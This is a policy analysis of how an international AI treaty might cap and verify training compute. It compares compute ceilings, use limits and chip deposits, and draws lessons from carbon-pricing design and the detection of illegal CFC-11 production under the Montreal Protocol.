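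*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures on how well its models predict the company's own code. Since early 2026, the error has been falling about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. A plot of error against release date doesn't separate the effects of extra computation and better methods. But if better methods account for much of the acceleration, a factor of 3 is out of date.

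One response is to limit a model's prediction error, or loss, instead of the computation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on loss. Negotiators would not have to lower such a limit every year, because a developer with better methods would reach it using less computation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), notes that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code. Kaplan therefore thinks a complete system would also have to account for that stage.

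A compute ceiling can include reinforcement learning, but its compute is awkward to count. The model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Generating an attempt takes much the same computation as answering a user. If the treaty counted only the compute used to update the model, a developer could use most of its compute for attempts and stay under the ceiling.

A finished model can also produce better results by reasoning for longer or trying a problem many times. A ceiling on training does not cover this computation, but a budget would. Scher and colleagues accepted in 2025 that controls on training would not be enough once someone had trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI development. States would then have to control how people run models, which would be more invasive. AI companies already use AI to build their next models,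 so a ceiling on training alone offers less protection than it did in 2025.

### Does a use limit spare harmless work?

A high ceiling on compute per run would restrict only a few large developers. Even the strict draft by Scher and colleagues allows larger runs for activities that officials consider safe, such as developing self-driving cars or medical technology.

Checking compliance with a ceiling on compute use would affect many more people than the ceiling itself. A data-centre operator would have to account for nearly everything its chips did to show that none took part in a secret training run. A bank that rents some of those chips to analyse its customers' accounts might have to keep records of that work and let inspectors repeat some of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits this burden by considering only work that occupies thousands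 of chips for several months. But as training methods improve, negotiators would have to lower the ceiling and extend inspections to smaller users.

A use limit would disrupt harmless work even more if governments distrusted the checks. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), they might demand to see every job that runs on the chips or, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let rival inspectors confirm it. Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as the fallback that makes a limit enforceable at declared sites even when the threshold is low. But a treaty that relied on shutdown would harm users as much as a ban on the chips. Better monitoring would therefore let a use limit spare more harmless work.

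### Old chips and released models

A use limit would apply equally to old and new chips. This is an advantage over a production cap, which takes years to affect the installed stock. Like a limit on installed chips, a use limit does not help with chips that inspectors never find.

Monitoring older chips may be harder, because some proposed methods rely on security features that only future chips would have. Ansari cites an estimate that developing these features would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to enter service. Inspectors could attach sensors to older chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether this would work in every case.

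A limit on training would not remove models that have already been trained. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published many of these models for anyone to download, so a ban on possession like the one Miotti and Wasil proposed would be very hard to enforce.

Scher and colleagues would let people keep using such models but ban training them further in any run above 10^23 FLOP. The 16 unmonitored H100s could perform that much computation in 73 days. Keeping unmonitored clusters this small therefore does much less to prevent someone from improving an old model than from training a new one. Someone could also do several runs just below the limit, unless the treaty limited their combined compute.

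### How inspectors would check use

In most proposals, the operator of a data centre first declares what its chips did, including which models they trained or ran, on what data and for how long. Baker and colleagues describe the rest as a kind of accounting, in which inspectors check that the declared work happened and followed the rules, and then that it adds up to all the computing the chips could have done.

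To test a declaration, inspectors can have a secure computing centre repeat randomly chosen parts of it. The arithmetic is the same as for sampling chips at a declared site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 3,200 samples give a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1% of its records, however many records there are. But a data centre with 200,000 H100s performs about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP a year at 16 bits and 40% utilisation, and 0.1% of that is more than twice a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. To catch a single run of 10^24 FLOP with the same confidence, inspectors would need about 8,000 samples, if each covered an equal amount of computation.

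That seems manageable. The computing centre is a bigger obstacle, since it needs access to trade secrets and both governments have to trust it not to leak them. Scher and Thiergart call this a tall order. AI chips also do not always produce the same result twice, so inspectors have to decide how closely results must match.

Samples test only the work that an operator has declared, so inspectors would use physical measurements to look for undeclared work. Chips draw electricity in different patterns when they train a model, answer users or sit idle. They also exchange far more data during training. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to prevent training as well as detect it. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections within the group but only a slow link to the outside. The link could carry answers to users but would be too slow for the group to take part efficiently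 in a larger training run.

The chips could also do some of the monitoring. Ansari describes a proposal to give each chip a built-in allowance that would fall with every authorised computation. This would be the most direct way to enforce a budget. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an owner could probably tamper with them.

### What was ready in 2025

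Researchers broadly agree that people can do some of the checking now, but most of the technology needs years of work. The table combines assessments by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart.

| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | Possible now, if governments grant access |
| Interviews, protection for whistleblowers, intelligence work | Possible with little preparation, but of uncertain effectiveness |
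| Slow links between groups of chips | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
| Repeating samples of declared work | Needs a computing centre that both sides trust |
| Power sensors and network taps | Could be added to existing chips, but technical problems remain |
| A separate monitoring processor beside each chip | One version might take less than two years to design and test |
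| Secure features inside the chip | Basic versions are common; secure ones need years of work and probably new chips |

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The methods that rely on people are weakest where loyalty or fear is strong, since a state could confine a secret project to a few trusted staff.

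Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort, even allowing for rapid improvement in training methods. But such improvement would make a fixed ceiling less restrictive over those five years. If methods improve threefold a year, the computation needed for a given model falls by a factor of 243 in that time. A model that now takes 10^24 FLOP would take about 4 × 10^21, less than half the amount at which Scher and colleagues would begin to require approval.

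### Progress in 2026

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that the most useful ones for a treaty, such as secure counters on the chip and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained, were the least mature. Most experiments published since then have involved sensors outside the chip.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the electric current flowing into one Nvidia H200. A monitoring program learned only from examples of permitted work and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training Kimpson had disguised. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, with a typical delay of three seconds. Earlier programs had learned from examples of training, and some did much worse against disguises absent from those examples.

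The result is encouraging, but it comes from one chip and a very small model. The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 200,000 chips would produce more than half a million false alarms a day. However, one alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, and inspectors could combine readings from neighbouring chips to reduce false alarms. The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If the operator trains a model while inspectors make that recording, the program can later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault.

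Measuring the amount of computation turned out to be harder. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied how much hidden work an operator could do on Nvidia A100s without its electricity use looking suspicious. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to the most the chips could do openly. When inspectors could also repeat the declared work and impose other restrictions, the hidden work they could not rule out fell to about 6% of capacity. At a site with 200,000 H100s, 6% of a year's full capacity would be about 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or ten times what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The 6% is an upper limit, so an operator may be able to hide less.

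Cankaya and colleagues propose placing taps on every cable that enters or leaves a data centre to record a short digital fingerprint of all the traffic. Inspectors could later ask for the data behind any fingerprint and have a secure facility check it. An operator could still train a model in secret but would struggle to get it out of the building through the monitored cables. The researchers have published only a design, and they estimate that a demonstration model would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

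The experiments with power and current give some reason to prefer a rule on kinds of work over a ceiling or a budget, because the sensors identified training much better than they measured quantities. However, a rule that allowed companies to run models but not train them would have to deal with reinforcement learning, in which developers do both at once.

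## What carbon pricing shows about where to place the obligation

Inspectors can count new AI chips at a few factories, but to learn what the chips compute they have to monitor thousands of data centres. Governments that put a price on carbon dioxide have faced a similar choice. They can charge the companies that extract and import fuel, or the people and firms that burn it. The firm that must report a quantity and is held responsible for it is called the *point of obligation*.

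An upstream obligation falls on mines, wells, refineries and importers, and a downstream one on power stations, factories and drivers. The price may be a tax or come from a cap, under which each firm must hand over one allowance for every tonne. The question of where to collect is much the same either way.

### One tonne of coal

Burning a tonne of ordinary hard coal releases about 2.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the charge on that coal is about $58.

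Under an upstream rule, the mine pays the $58, so nobody has to measure the power station's emissions. The mine adds the $58 to the price of the coal. The power station makes about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity from the tonne and charges its customers about 2.3 cents more per kilowatt-hour.

Under a downstream rule, the mine pays nothing. The power station works out its emissions from fuel records or a sensor in the chimney, pays the $58 and raises its price by the same 2.3 cents. A government could go further downstream and charge households, but it would have to work out which power station supplied each one.

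The burden of a tax does not depend on which firm sends the money to the government, so customers pay the same whichever firm does. Metcalf and Weisbach (2009), in *The Design of a Carbon Tax*, combine this principle with the fact that a unit of fossil fuel emits the same amount of carbon wherever and whenever someone burns it. A government can therefore collect the tax wherever collection is cheapest.

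The two rules stop being equivalent if the power station captures 90% of its carbon dioxide and stores it underground. Under the downstream rule, its bill falls to about $6. Under the upstream rule, the mine has already paid $58, so the power station saves nothing by capturing the gas unless the government gives it a credit of about $52.

### How few firms could cover American emissions

Metcalf and Weisbach looked for the cheapest place to tax each fuel in the United States, using figures from 2006 to 2008.

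| Fuel | Where to collect | Number | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | Mines | 1,438 | 1,470 coal-fired generating units |
| Oil | Refineries | 146 | 247 million motor vehicles |
| Natural gas | Large processing plants | 530 | Almost 450,000 wells |

With importers added, the government could cover about 80% of the country's greenhouse gas emissions by collecting the tax at fewer than 3,000 points. Adding sources such as 116 cement plants, 23 steel mills and roughly 1,800 landfills could raise coverage to almost 90%. Metcalf and Weisbach expected the extra cost to be modest, but they had no data on administrative costs and called these judgements preliminary.

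The stage with the fewest facilities is not always the one furthest upstream. There are far fewer gas processing plants than gas wells, and the numbers of coal mines and coal-fired power stations were nearly equal.

### When the two rules give different results

Mansur (2012), in *Upstream versus Downstream Implementation of Climate Policy*, sets out when the choice matters. A firm's emissions are

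emissions = q × F × r

where q is its output, F is the carbon in the fuel it uses per unit of output, and r is the share of that carbon that reaches the air. A downstream price t costs the firm t × q × F × r. An upstream price costs it t × q × F, whatever r is.

If r is always 1, the two charges have the same effect, even if monopolies control both the fuel and the final product. If firms can lower r, an upstream charge gives them no reason to do so. American power stations have installed many scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from exhaust gas, because US law put a price on emissions. A charge on the sulphur in coal would have encouraged them to buy lower-sulphur coal but not to install scrubbers.

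For each possible stage, Mansur then adds up four costs:

total cost = missed reductions + (number of firms × cost of monitoring each) + leakage + losses from faulty credits

Leakage is the rise in emissions among firms that the rule does not cover. The best stage for the obligation is the one with the lowest total, so better monitoring technology could move the obligation's best stage downstream.

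*Comment on "Upstream versus Downstream Implementation of Climate Policy"* (Williams, 2012) argues that upstream regulation was clearly better for carbon because it involved far fewer firms and missed almost no reductions, since carbon capture was not economically viable. For pollutants in general, it argues that either upstream or downstream regulation could be better.

### Systems in operation

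The European Union has built one system of each kind, while California's combines them.

| System | Who must hand over allowances | Number | Share of emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, original system (2005) | Power stations, factories, airlines, shipping companies | 12,410 in 2024 | About 40% |
| EU, second system (due in 2028) | Fuel suppliers | About 11,400 | Roughly a third |
| California | Power stations, factories, electricity importers, fuel suppliers | Around 400 | About 80% of the state's |

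The original EU system is downstream. The European Commission's *Technical information* (2025) lists 8,704 power stations and factories, 393 aircraft operators and 3,313 shipping companies. About 71% of the power stations and factories emit less than 50,000 tonnes a year, while 567 emit more than 500,000. Governments may exempt the smallest sites if they apply other measures to them. The 621 sites exempted in 2024 emitted only 0.3% as much as those that remained.

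This system shows that a downstream rule can work with thousands of firms. Operators responsible for over 99% of emissions met their obligations on time in 2024, according to the European Commission's report *On the functioning of the European carbon market in 2024* (2025). A firm that surrenders too few allowances pays €100 for each missing tonne, adjusted for inflation, and still owes the allowances. If a firm doesn't submit an acceptable emissions report, officials make a cautious estimate of its emissions, as they did for 62 sites in 2024. But these sites are known and have fuel bills, and few governments have a reason to help hide them.

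The EU's second system, ETS2, covers fuel burned in road vehicles, buildings and small industry. The obligation falls on fuel suppliers, because no one could monitor every car and boiler. The law firm HFW cites a Commission estimate of 7,000 oil tax warehouses, 1,400 gas suppliers and 3,000 coal suppliers, so ETS2 will regulate almost as many firms as the EU's downstream system. Existing records seem to have mattered more than keeping the number of regulated firms to a minimum. In Ireland, for example, the regulated firms are generally those already registered for fuel taxes, according to the Irish Climate Secretariat's *EU Emissions Trading System 2* (updated in October 2026).

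ETS2 was due to start in 2027, but the European Commission's *About the ETS2* now says it will become fully operational in 2028. Suppliers have had to monitor emissions since 2025. Pressure for another delay has grown because the Iran war has raised energy prices. Clean Energy Wire's *Merz urges EU to stick to 2028 start of carbon price* (2026) reports that the German chancellor opposes any further change, as do the governments in Euronews' *Eight EU countries draw battle lines over future of carbon market* (2026). Collecting from suppliers has spared households the paperwork, but governments still disagree over what households will pay.

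In California, power stations and large factories are responsible for their own emissions, fuel suppliers for their customers' emissions, and electricity importers for the emissions from generating that electricity in other states. Mansur warns that rules on the source of electricity can lead to "reshuffling", in which producers sell their cleaner power to regulated buyers and their dirtier power to everyone else. The regulated buyers' reported emissions fall, but total emissions stay the same.

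New Zealand also places most of its obligation for fuel upstream, but it lets some large fuel buyers take over the obligation from their suppliers. This suits a buyer that would rather manage its own allowances than pay whatever its supplier adds to the price.

### The argument for the narrowest point

The case for collecting from a few firms upstream rests on four premises:

1. A few firms handle nearly all of the input, so officials can watch them cheaply.
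2. An adjustment at the border can deal with producers in countries that have no such rule.
3. Each unit of the input does the same harm, whoever uses it.
4. If some of the input does no harm, a credit can return the charge.

All four premises are close enough to true for fossil fuels. An AI treaty would probably set a limit rather than a tax, but a limit on chips would work as well as a limit on fuel only if the same premises held for chips.

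### Few firms, but many old chips

AI chips come closer than coal to meeting the condition that only a few firms need to be regulated. TSMC makes about 90% of advanced processor wafers, and three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. An American carbon tax would need over 2,000 collection points.

Regulating a narrow point in the supply chain also makes favouritism harder. Williams notes that a government can easily exempt older cars from a rule on vehicles, but not from a rule on refineries. Similarly, a government that inspected data centres could excuse a favoured AI company, while a limit on TSMC's output would affect all of TSMC's customers.

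The main weakness of a charge on new chips, as with a production cap, is that it would miss the 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had already bought by the end of 2025. A charge on fuel mostly avoids this problem because people burn most fuel soon after they buy it.

Carbon pricing has a similar problem with the fluorinated gases in existing refrigerators and air conditioners. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2005 that these gases had the warming effect of almost 21 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about three times annual American emissions. Metcalf and Weisbach would pay owners to dispose of the gases properly, even though nobody had paid a charge on the gases. A treaty could also pay owners to destroy old chips, but at $5,000 per H100-equivalent, destroying 20 million would cost $100 billion.

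### What a border charge could do

Border adjustments are difficult because a customs officer cannot tell from a steel beam how much coal its maker burned. Metcalf and Weisbach suggest charging a presumed rate, based on average emissions, and letting importers prove that theirs were lower. The EU's border charge, whose main phase began in 2026, can likewise use either default values or verified figures. It exempts importers that bring in less than 50 tonnes of the covered goods a year, according to the Climate Secretariat.

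Chips are easier to assess than steel, because regulators can tell a chip's speed from its model without knowing how the factory made it. The factory is also a good place to limit leakage. By Mansur's reasoning, a rule should apply at the stage where suppliers it doesn't cover can expand least. A country outside a treaty could build a data centre much faster than a leading chip factory, which also needs machines that few companies make. China's separate supply chain reduces this advantage of applying the limit at the factory.

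Trained models, the product of the chips, are harder to deal with. A model is made with computation much as steel is made with coal, but it can cross a border as data. Governments could presume how much computation was used to train a foreign model, charge its developer for market access on that basis, and let the developer prove a lower figure. That would protect domestic companies from being undercut. But if the Parties fear a single dangerous model, a charge on selling it comes too late, because the model has already been trained.

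### Why a chip is not like a tonne of coal

The premise of equal harm fails if the treaty is meant to prevent particular training runs. In Mansur's formula, r would then be the share of a chip's work that the treaty forbids. For coal without carbon capture, r is 1, but for a chip it may be 0 in a hospital and 1 in a forbidden training run. The chip's owner can change r in an afternoon by loading different software.

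A charge on every chip is a poor way to discourage the forbidden run because it also falls on harmless uses. Suppose manufacturers pay $20,000 per H100-equivalent and each chip works for five years at 40% utilisation. A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses up the working lives of about 1,600 chips, which carry about $32 million in charges. Renting H100s for that run at $2.35 an hour would cost about $160 million, so the charge adds a fifth to the developer's costs, which a large AI company could easily afford. A hospital that buys 100 chips for harmless work pays an extra $2 million, and it would probably be priced out before the charge was high enough to stop the developer.

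The principle that it doesn't matter who pays applies to money, but some obligations also require knowledge. A mining company can pay a carbon price on a tonne of coal without knowing who will burn it, because the harm is the same whoever does. TSMC could also pay a charge on each chip, but it could not take responsibility for what the chip computes three years later, because it would not know.

The premise does hold if the purpose is to slow the growth of the world's total computing power. Each H100-equivalent adds the same amount to that total, whether a hospital or an AI company buys it. Even then, computing power is less closely linked to danger than coal is, because the carbon in a tonne of coal is fixed, while better training methods let developers get more from each operation every year.

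### Credits for harmless use

Carbon taxes have to allow for fuel that nobody burns. All the carbon in asphalt stays in the road, while products retain about 62% of the carbon in fuel used as a chemical raw material and lubricants retain 9% of theirs. Metcalf and Weisbach would give a full credit for asphalt and a 62% credit for raw materials, whichever factory used them. Firms could sell their credits, since the firm that stores the carbon is often not the one that paid the tax.

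A flat credit by type of buyer would not work for chips, because a hospital can rent out or sell its chips, whereas asphalt stays in the road. Averages can also be wrong, as the Parties to the Montreal Protocol learned when much more feedstock escaped than they had assumed.

A deposit with a refund comes closer to what a chip treaty would need. Metcalf and Weisbach describe a car whose air conditioner contains enough gas to incur a $1,000 tax if it all escaped. The buyer pays the $1,000 up front, and whoever scraps the car gets a refund for the gas they recover. Nobody has to measure leaks, because whoever claims the refund must show how much gas they recovered.

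For chips, the $20,000 could be the deposit. The manufacturer would pay it and add it to the price, and the owner would get back $4,000 for each year in which it proved that the chip had done only permitted work. The hospital with 100 chips would recover its $2 million over five years, losing only the interest. The owner of 10,000 hidden chips would forfeit $200 million, which would matter to most companies but probably not to a government with a secret project.

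The main attraction of a refund is that it shifts the burden of proof from inspectors to owners, who would have to show that they had followed the rules. A bank or an army could keep its work private by giving up the refund, but its chips would then remain a gap in the treaty.

To pay such refunds, the Parties would need a good deal of machinery downstream:

- a register that links each deposit to a particular chip and follows the chip when it is sold;
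- an agreed definition of permitted work;
- evidence for all of a chip's working hours, because a chip that serves patients for eleven months could spend the twelfth in a forbidden run;
- verifiers whom rival governments trust, with access to every site that claims a refund.

Establishing what the chips at each data centre had computed would be a bigger problem than the number of sites. Somewhere between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres can hold at least 100 H100-equivalents, and the EU already checks 8,704 power stations and factories with 94 accredited verifiers. But a verifier at a power station can rely largely on fuel records and meters, while the methods for checking a data centre's workloads are still immature.

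Credits also go wrong when the owner knows more than the regulator. Mansur analyses this for firms that earn credits by emitting less than a baseline, the regulator's estimate of what they would otherwise have emitted. Suppose the regulator sets the baseline at 100 tonnes when the true figure is 60, and the firm can cut its emissions to 50 for $1,000. At $25 a tonne, the firm earns $1,250 for a supposed cut of 50 tonnes, so it goes ahead. The real cut is 10 tonnes, worth $250. If other firms use the credits to emit more, total emissions rise by 40 tonnes.

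A chip deposit would avoid having to guess the baseline, because the rules would treat every chip as restricted until its owner proved otherwise. It would still depend on accurate checks, and small errors matter much more than they do for carbon. If a carbon credit is 6% too large, 6% too much gas escapes. Checks on chips' power use could leave 6% of capacity unexplained, which at a large site would be enough for a very large secret training run. The owner could carry out the run that the treaty was meant to prevent and still collect a full refund.

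A treaty might do better to base the credit on how the chips are connected. Carbon in asphalt earns a credit because it will stay there, whatever the road's owner intends. The nearest equivalent is the 128-chip group that Scher and Thiergart describe, whose slow outside link keeps it out of large training runs. Inspectors would check cables and seals without needing to see patients' records or a company's software. Most hospitals and universities could probably manage with groups of that size.

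Owners might still rewire the groups between visits, and developers are getting better at training over slow connections. The credit would also depend on where the Parties set the ceiling. At 40% utilisation, a group of 128 H100s would need about 62 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so it would be almost harmless under a ceiling at that level. If the ceiling were 10^24 FLOP, the group could exceed it in about seven and a half months without any outside connection, and inspectors would again have to check what it computed.

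## The CFC-11 discovery and checking by results

Scientists uncovered the best-known breach of the Montreal Protocol by measuring the air thousands of kilometres from the factories. They did this without the site access that inspections require or the honest entries that registers depend on. Outcome-based verification like this checks compliance by measuring the effect that the Parties want to prevent, whatever the Parties report.

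### A decline that slowed

Manufacturers used CFC-11 to blow insulating foam, among other things. Developing countries had until 2010 to stop making it, but the production governments reported was already close to zero by 2006. After that, most emissions were expected to come from CFC-11 leaking out of old foam and equipment, and those leaks should have shrunk a little each year.

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) compared this expectation with air samples from remote sites run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The concentration of CFC-11 fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion (ppt) a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only 1.0 ppt a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017.

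A falling concentration can hide large emissions, because sunlight in the stratosphere destroys some of the gas every year. The calculation is

emissions = change in the amount in the air + (amount in the air ÷ lifetime)

where the lifetime is the average time a molecule survives. In the mid-2010s the air held about 230 ppt of CFC-11. Each ppt is roughly 23,000 tonnes, so the total was about 5.3 million tonnes. With the lifetime of 57.5 years that Montzka and colleagues used, sunlight destroyed about 92,000 tonnes a year. The amount in the air fell by only about 25,000 tonnes a year, so somebody must have been releasing the other 67,000.

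CFC-11 emissions were an estimated 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 and 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000.

*Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), a review by the treaty's scientific panel, gives a best estimate of 52 years for the gas's lifetime and a range of 43 to 67. Over that range, the calculation above gives emissions of 54,000 to 98,000 tonnes a year. But an error in the lifetime shifts the estimates for both periods in the same direction, so it adds only about 1,500 tonnes to the uncertainty in the increase. Scientists could therefore be much surer that emissions had risen than of how large they were.

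Montzka and colleagues then had to rule out explanations other than rising emissions. One was a change in air circulation between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere, which can slow the decline in CFC-11 concentrations for a few years. Their simulations suggested that this might explain up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. It could not explain why the gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, which happened in the simulations only when emissions rose. Another clue was that, after 2012, CFC-11 in autumn samples from Mauna Loa in Hawaii began to rise and fall together with industrial gases from eastern Asia.

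The other possible explanation was the bank, which held about 1.42 million tonnes in 2008. If it lost 54,000 tonnes a year, a little over a million tonnes remained by 2015. Emissions of 67,000 tonnes would then have been more than 6% of the bank, up from less than 4% in 2008. There is no obvious reason for old foam to start leaking that much faster. Demolishing old buildings could release more gas, but this should have shown up first in rich countries, which used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, and American emissions were falling. Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

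The estimate has held up fairly well. An official assessment later in 2018 added data from a second network and put the increase at about 10,000 tonnes. In 2021 Montzka's team corrected for the weather more carefully and again got 13,000 tonnes, though with a wider margin of error of 7,000 tonnes.

### From Hawaii to the foam factories

Measurements at remote sites can show that emissions have risen, but they are poor at showing where. To locate the source, scientists need stations just downwind of it, where passing pollution raises the concentration for a few hours or days. They combine these short rises with weather models to work out which areas the air crossed.

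*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used measurements from stations at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. The increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*. Chipperfield and colleagues put the rise in eastern China at about 7,000 tonnes a year, or 60% of the global rise, with a margin of error of 40 percentage points either way. Eastern China might therefore account for anywhere from a fifth of the global rise to all of it.

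The international assessment of 2022 said that scientists had found the source region for at least half of the unexpected CFC-11 emissions, according to NOAA. Nobody has located the rest, partly because of where the monitoring stations are. Chipperfield and colleagues list 20 in the global networks, and none is in South Asia or on the mainland of Africa or South America. The source region that scientists did find happened to be within range of the station at Gosan.

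The atmospheric data also could not identify the industry responsible, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, asked companies directly and in 2018 obtained evidence that 18 of them, in ten Chinese provinces, were using CFC-11 to make foam. EIA's *Blowing It* reports that executives described this as common practice in their industry. Some of the companies supplied samples, and laboratory tests reported in EIA's *Tip of the Iceberg* confirmed that the foam contained CFC-11.

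China's environment ministry rejected the 2019 finding about eastern China, but it agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise the penalties for illegal production. The authorities also closed some illegal plants. But in 2018 and 2019, official inspectors with full legal powers found only small amounts of production compared with what scientists abroad had inferred from atmospheric measurements.

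### The fall in emissions

*A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) reports that global emissions dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, roughly the level of 2008–2012. Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the fall, again with a wide margin of error. The gap between the hemispheres had begun to narrow around the middle of 2018, soon after the first paper came out in May. Emissions had already returned to their earlier level when the pandemic began, so an economic slowdown cannot be the cause. Montzka and colleagues think stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the fall.

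Stopping the emissions early made a large difference. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the unexpected emissions totalled 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes by 2019 and will delay the global recovery of the ozone layer by 0.4 to 1.3 years. They also cite an earlier calculation that if emissions had stayed at 67,000 tonnes a year, chlorine over the poles would have taken about 20 years longer to return to its 1980 level.

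Some of the damage is still to come, because most of the illegal gas probably went into foam that will leak for decades. Montzka and colleagues estimate that factories made 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018, well above the amount that escaped at the time. By the start of 2020, this production had therefore added 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes to the bank, the CFC-11 still held in foam and other products.

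### Limiting one stage and measuring another

The Montreal Protocol caps production of CFC-11 but not emissions, and scientists discovered the production breach by measuring emissions. The breach did not show up in the treaty's own accounts, because they still balance when a factory hides its output.

Negotiators can set a limit where governments have control, as they did with CFC factories, and check compliance at a different stage, where violations are hardest to hide. Checking from a distance is less precise, however. The estimate for illegal production, 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes, is wide because scientists had to guess how much of the gas stayed in the foam. They were also unsure how fast the older bank was leaking, so emissions in 2019 may have been anywhere from 1,000 to 50,000 tonnes above what that bank should have released. Some illegal production could have continued within that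 range.

The method was also slow. Emissions began to rise in 2013, the first paper appeared in 2018, and scientists located the main source in 2019. A single year's estimate can be off by up to 3,000 tonnes, not counting error from the weather, so it took several years of data to establish a rise of 13,000 tonnes. Scientists might never have noticed a breach of 5,000 tonnes a year. Missing a breach of that size is tolerable for the ozone layer, because it is less than 2% of emissions at their peak in the 1980s.

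Coverage may now be getting worse. *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reports that the World Meteorological Organization warned in September 2026 that scientists were losing the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery. Two months later the Parties discussed new stations for regions with few, particularly in the Global South. They could not agree on arrangements for the host countries and adopted no decision, the Ozone Secretariat reports.

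Emissions of carbon tetrachloride have been higher than expected for many years, but measuring them has not shown that anyone broke the Montreal Protocol. Some of the emissions come from the chemical's use as a feedstock, which the protocol exempts.

### Why it worked for CFC-11

Four conditions made the discovery possible:

- CFC-11 mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a violator's emissions eventually reach instruments in other countries. Air takes about a year to pass between the hemispheres.
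- Sunlight destroys it at a roughly known rate, which lets scientists convert a concentration into emissions.
- It has no large natural source. Researchers who analysed air trapped in old polar snow found no detectable CFC-11 from before the industrial era of the gas. After 2010 the only large lawful source was the bank, whose leaks should have changed slowly.
- Two research networks measured it independently of the producers and of each other. One was NOAA's and the other was the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment. Both have records that go back to the late 1970s, about a decade before the treaty.

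Some arms control agreements can rely on similar signals. For example, seismometers in other countries detect an underground nuclear explosion within minutes. A training run sends no comparable signal across a border, so monitors of an AI treaty would have to look for indirect signs. The table compares three candidates.

| Condition | Abilities of released models | National electricity use | Cyberattacks or discoveries made with AI |
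|---|---|---|---|
| The signal reaches outsiders | Only if the developer releases the model | Mostly through the government's own figures | Often, but not always recognisable as the work of AI |
| Known conversion to chips or computation | Rough, and it changes every year | Fair for the number of chips running, poor for what they compute | None |
| Few innocent sources | No, because lawful models have similar abilities | No, because everything else uses electricity | No |
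| Independent measurement | Yes | In part | In part |

### Judging a run by the model it produced

The abilities of released models are probably the best of these candidates. Anyone with access can test a model, and the developer cannot easily dispute a result that others can repeat. But abilities are hard to convert into computation. On the estimates quoted earlier, the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of two to six a year, whereas CFC-11 breaks down at nearly the same rate every year.

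Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and monitors last measured the relationship between computation and ability two years ago. If methods could have improved as much as sixfold a year since then, a lawful developer might now be able to build a model that would have taken 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP two years ago. Monitors who want to avoid false accusations therefore have to tolerate any model up to that level of ability. But if methods actually improved only twofold a year, reaching that level would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so a violator could use nine times the permitted computation without arousing suspicion.

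Monitors could reduce this error as the CFC-11 researchers did, by looking at differences. They would compare a suspect's models with those released in the same year by other developers whose use of computation inspectors had checked. Progress in methods that everyone shares would then largely cancel out. A large unexplained lead would be a reason to inspect but would not prove a breach, because the suspect might have found a better method or trained its model on the output of another developer's model.

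This comparison needs records from before the treaty. Atmospheric scientists already had about ten years of data when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. AI evaluators would also need to start early, recording what lawful models can do and verified figures for the computation used to produce them. For computation, they now mostly have developers' own figures or outside estimates.

The worst problem is that a developer can keep a model to itself. A foam factory had no practical way to stop its gas from reaching Hawaii, but a government with a secret AI project can use its model internally and publish nothing, or release a weakened version. If released models became evidence of a breach, violators would have one more reason not to release them.

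### Electricity and other traces

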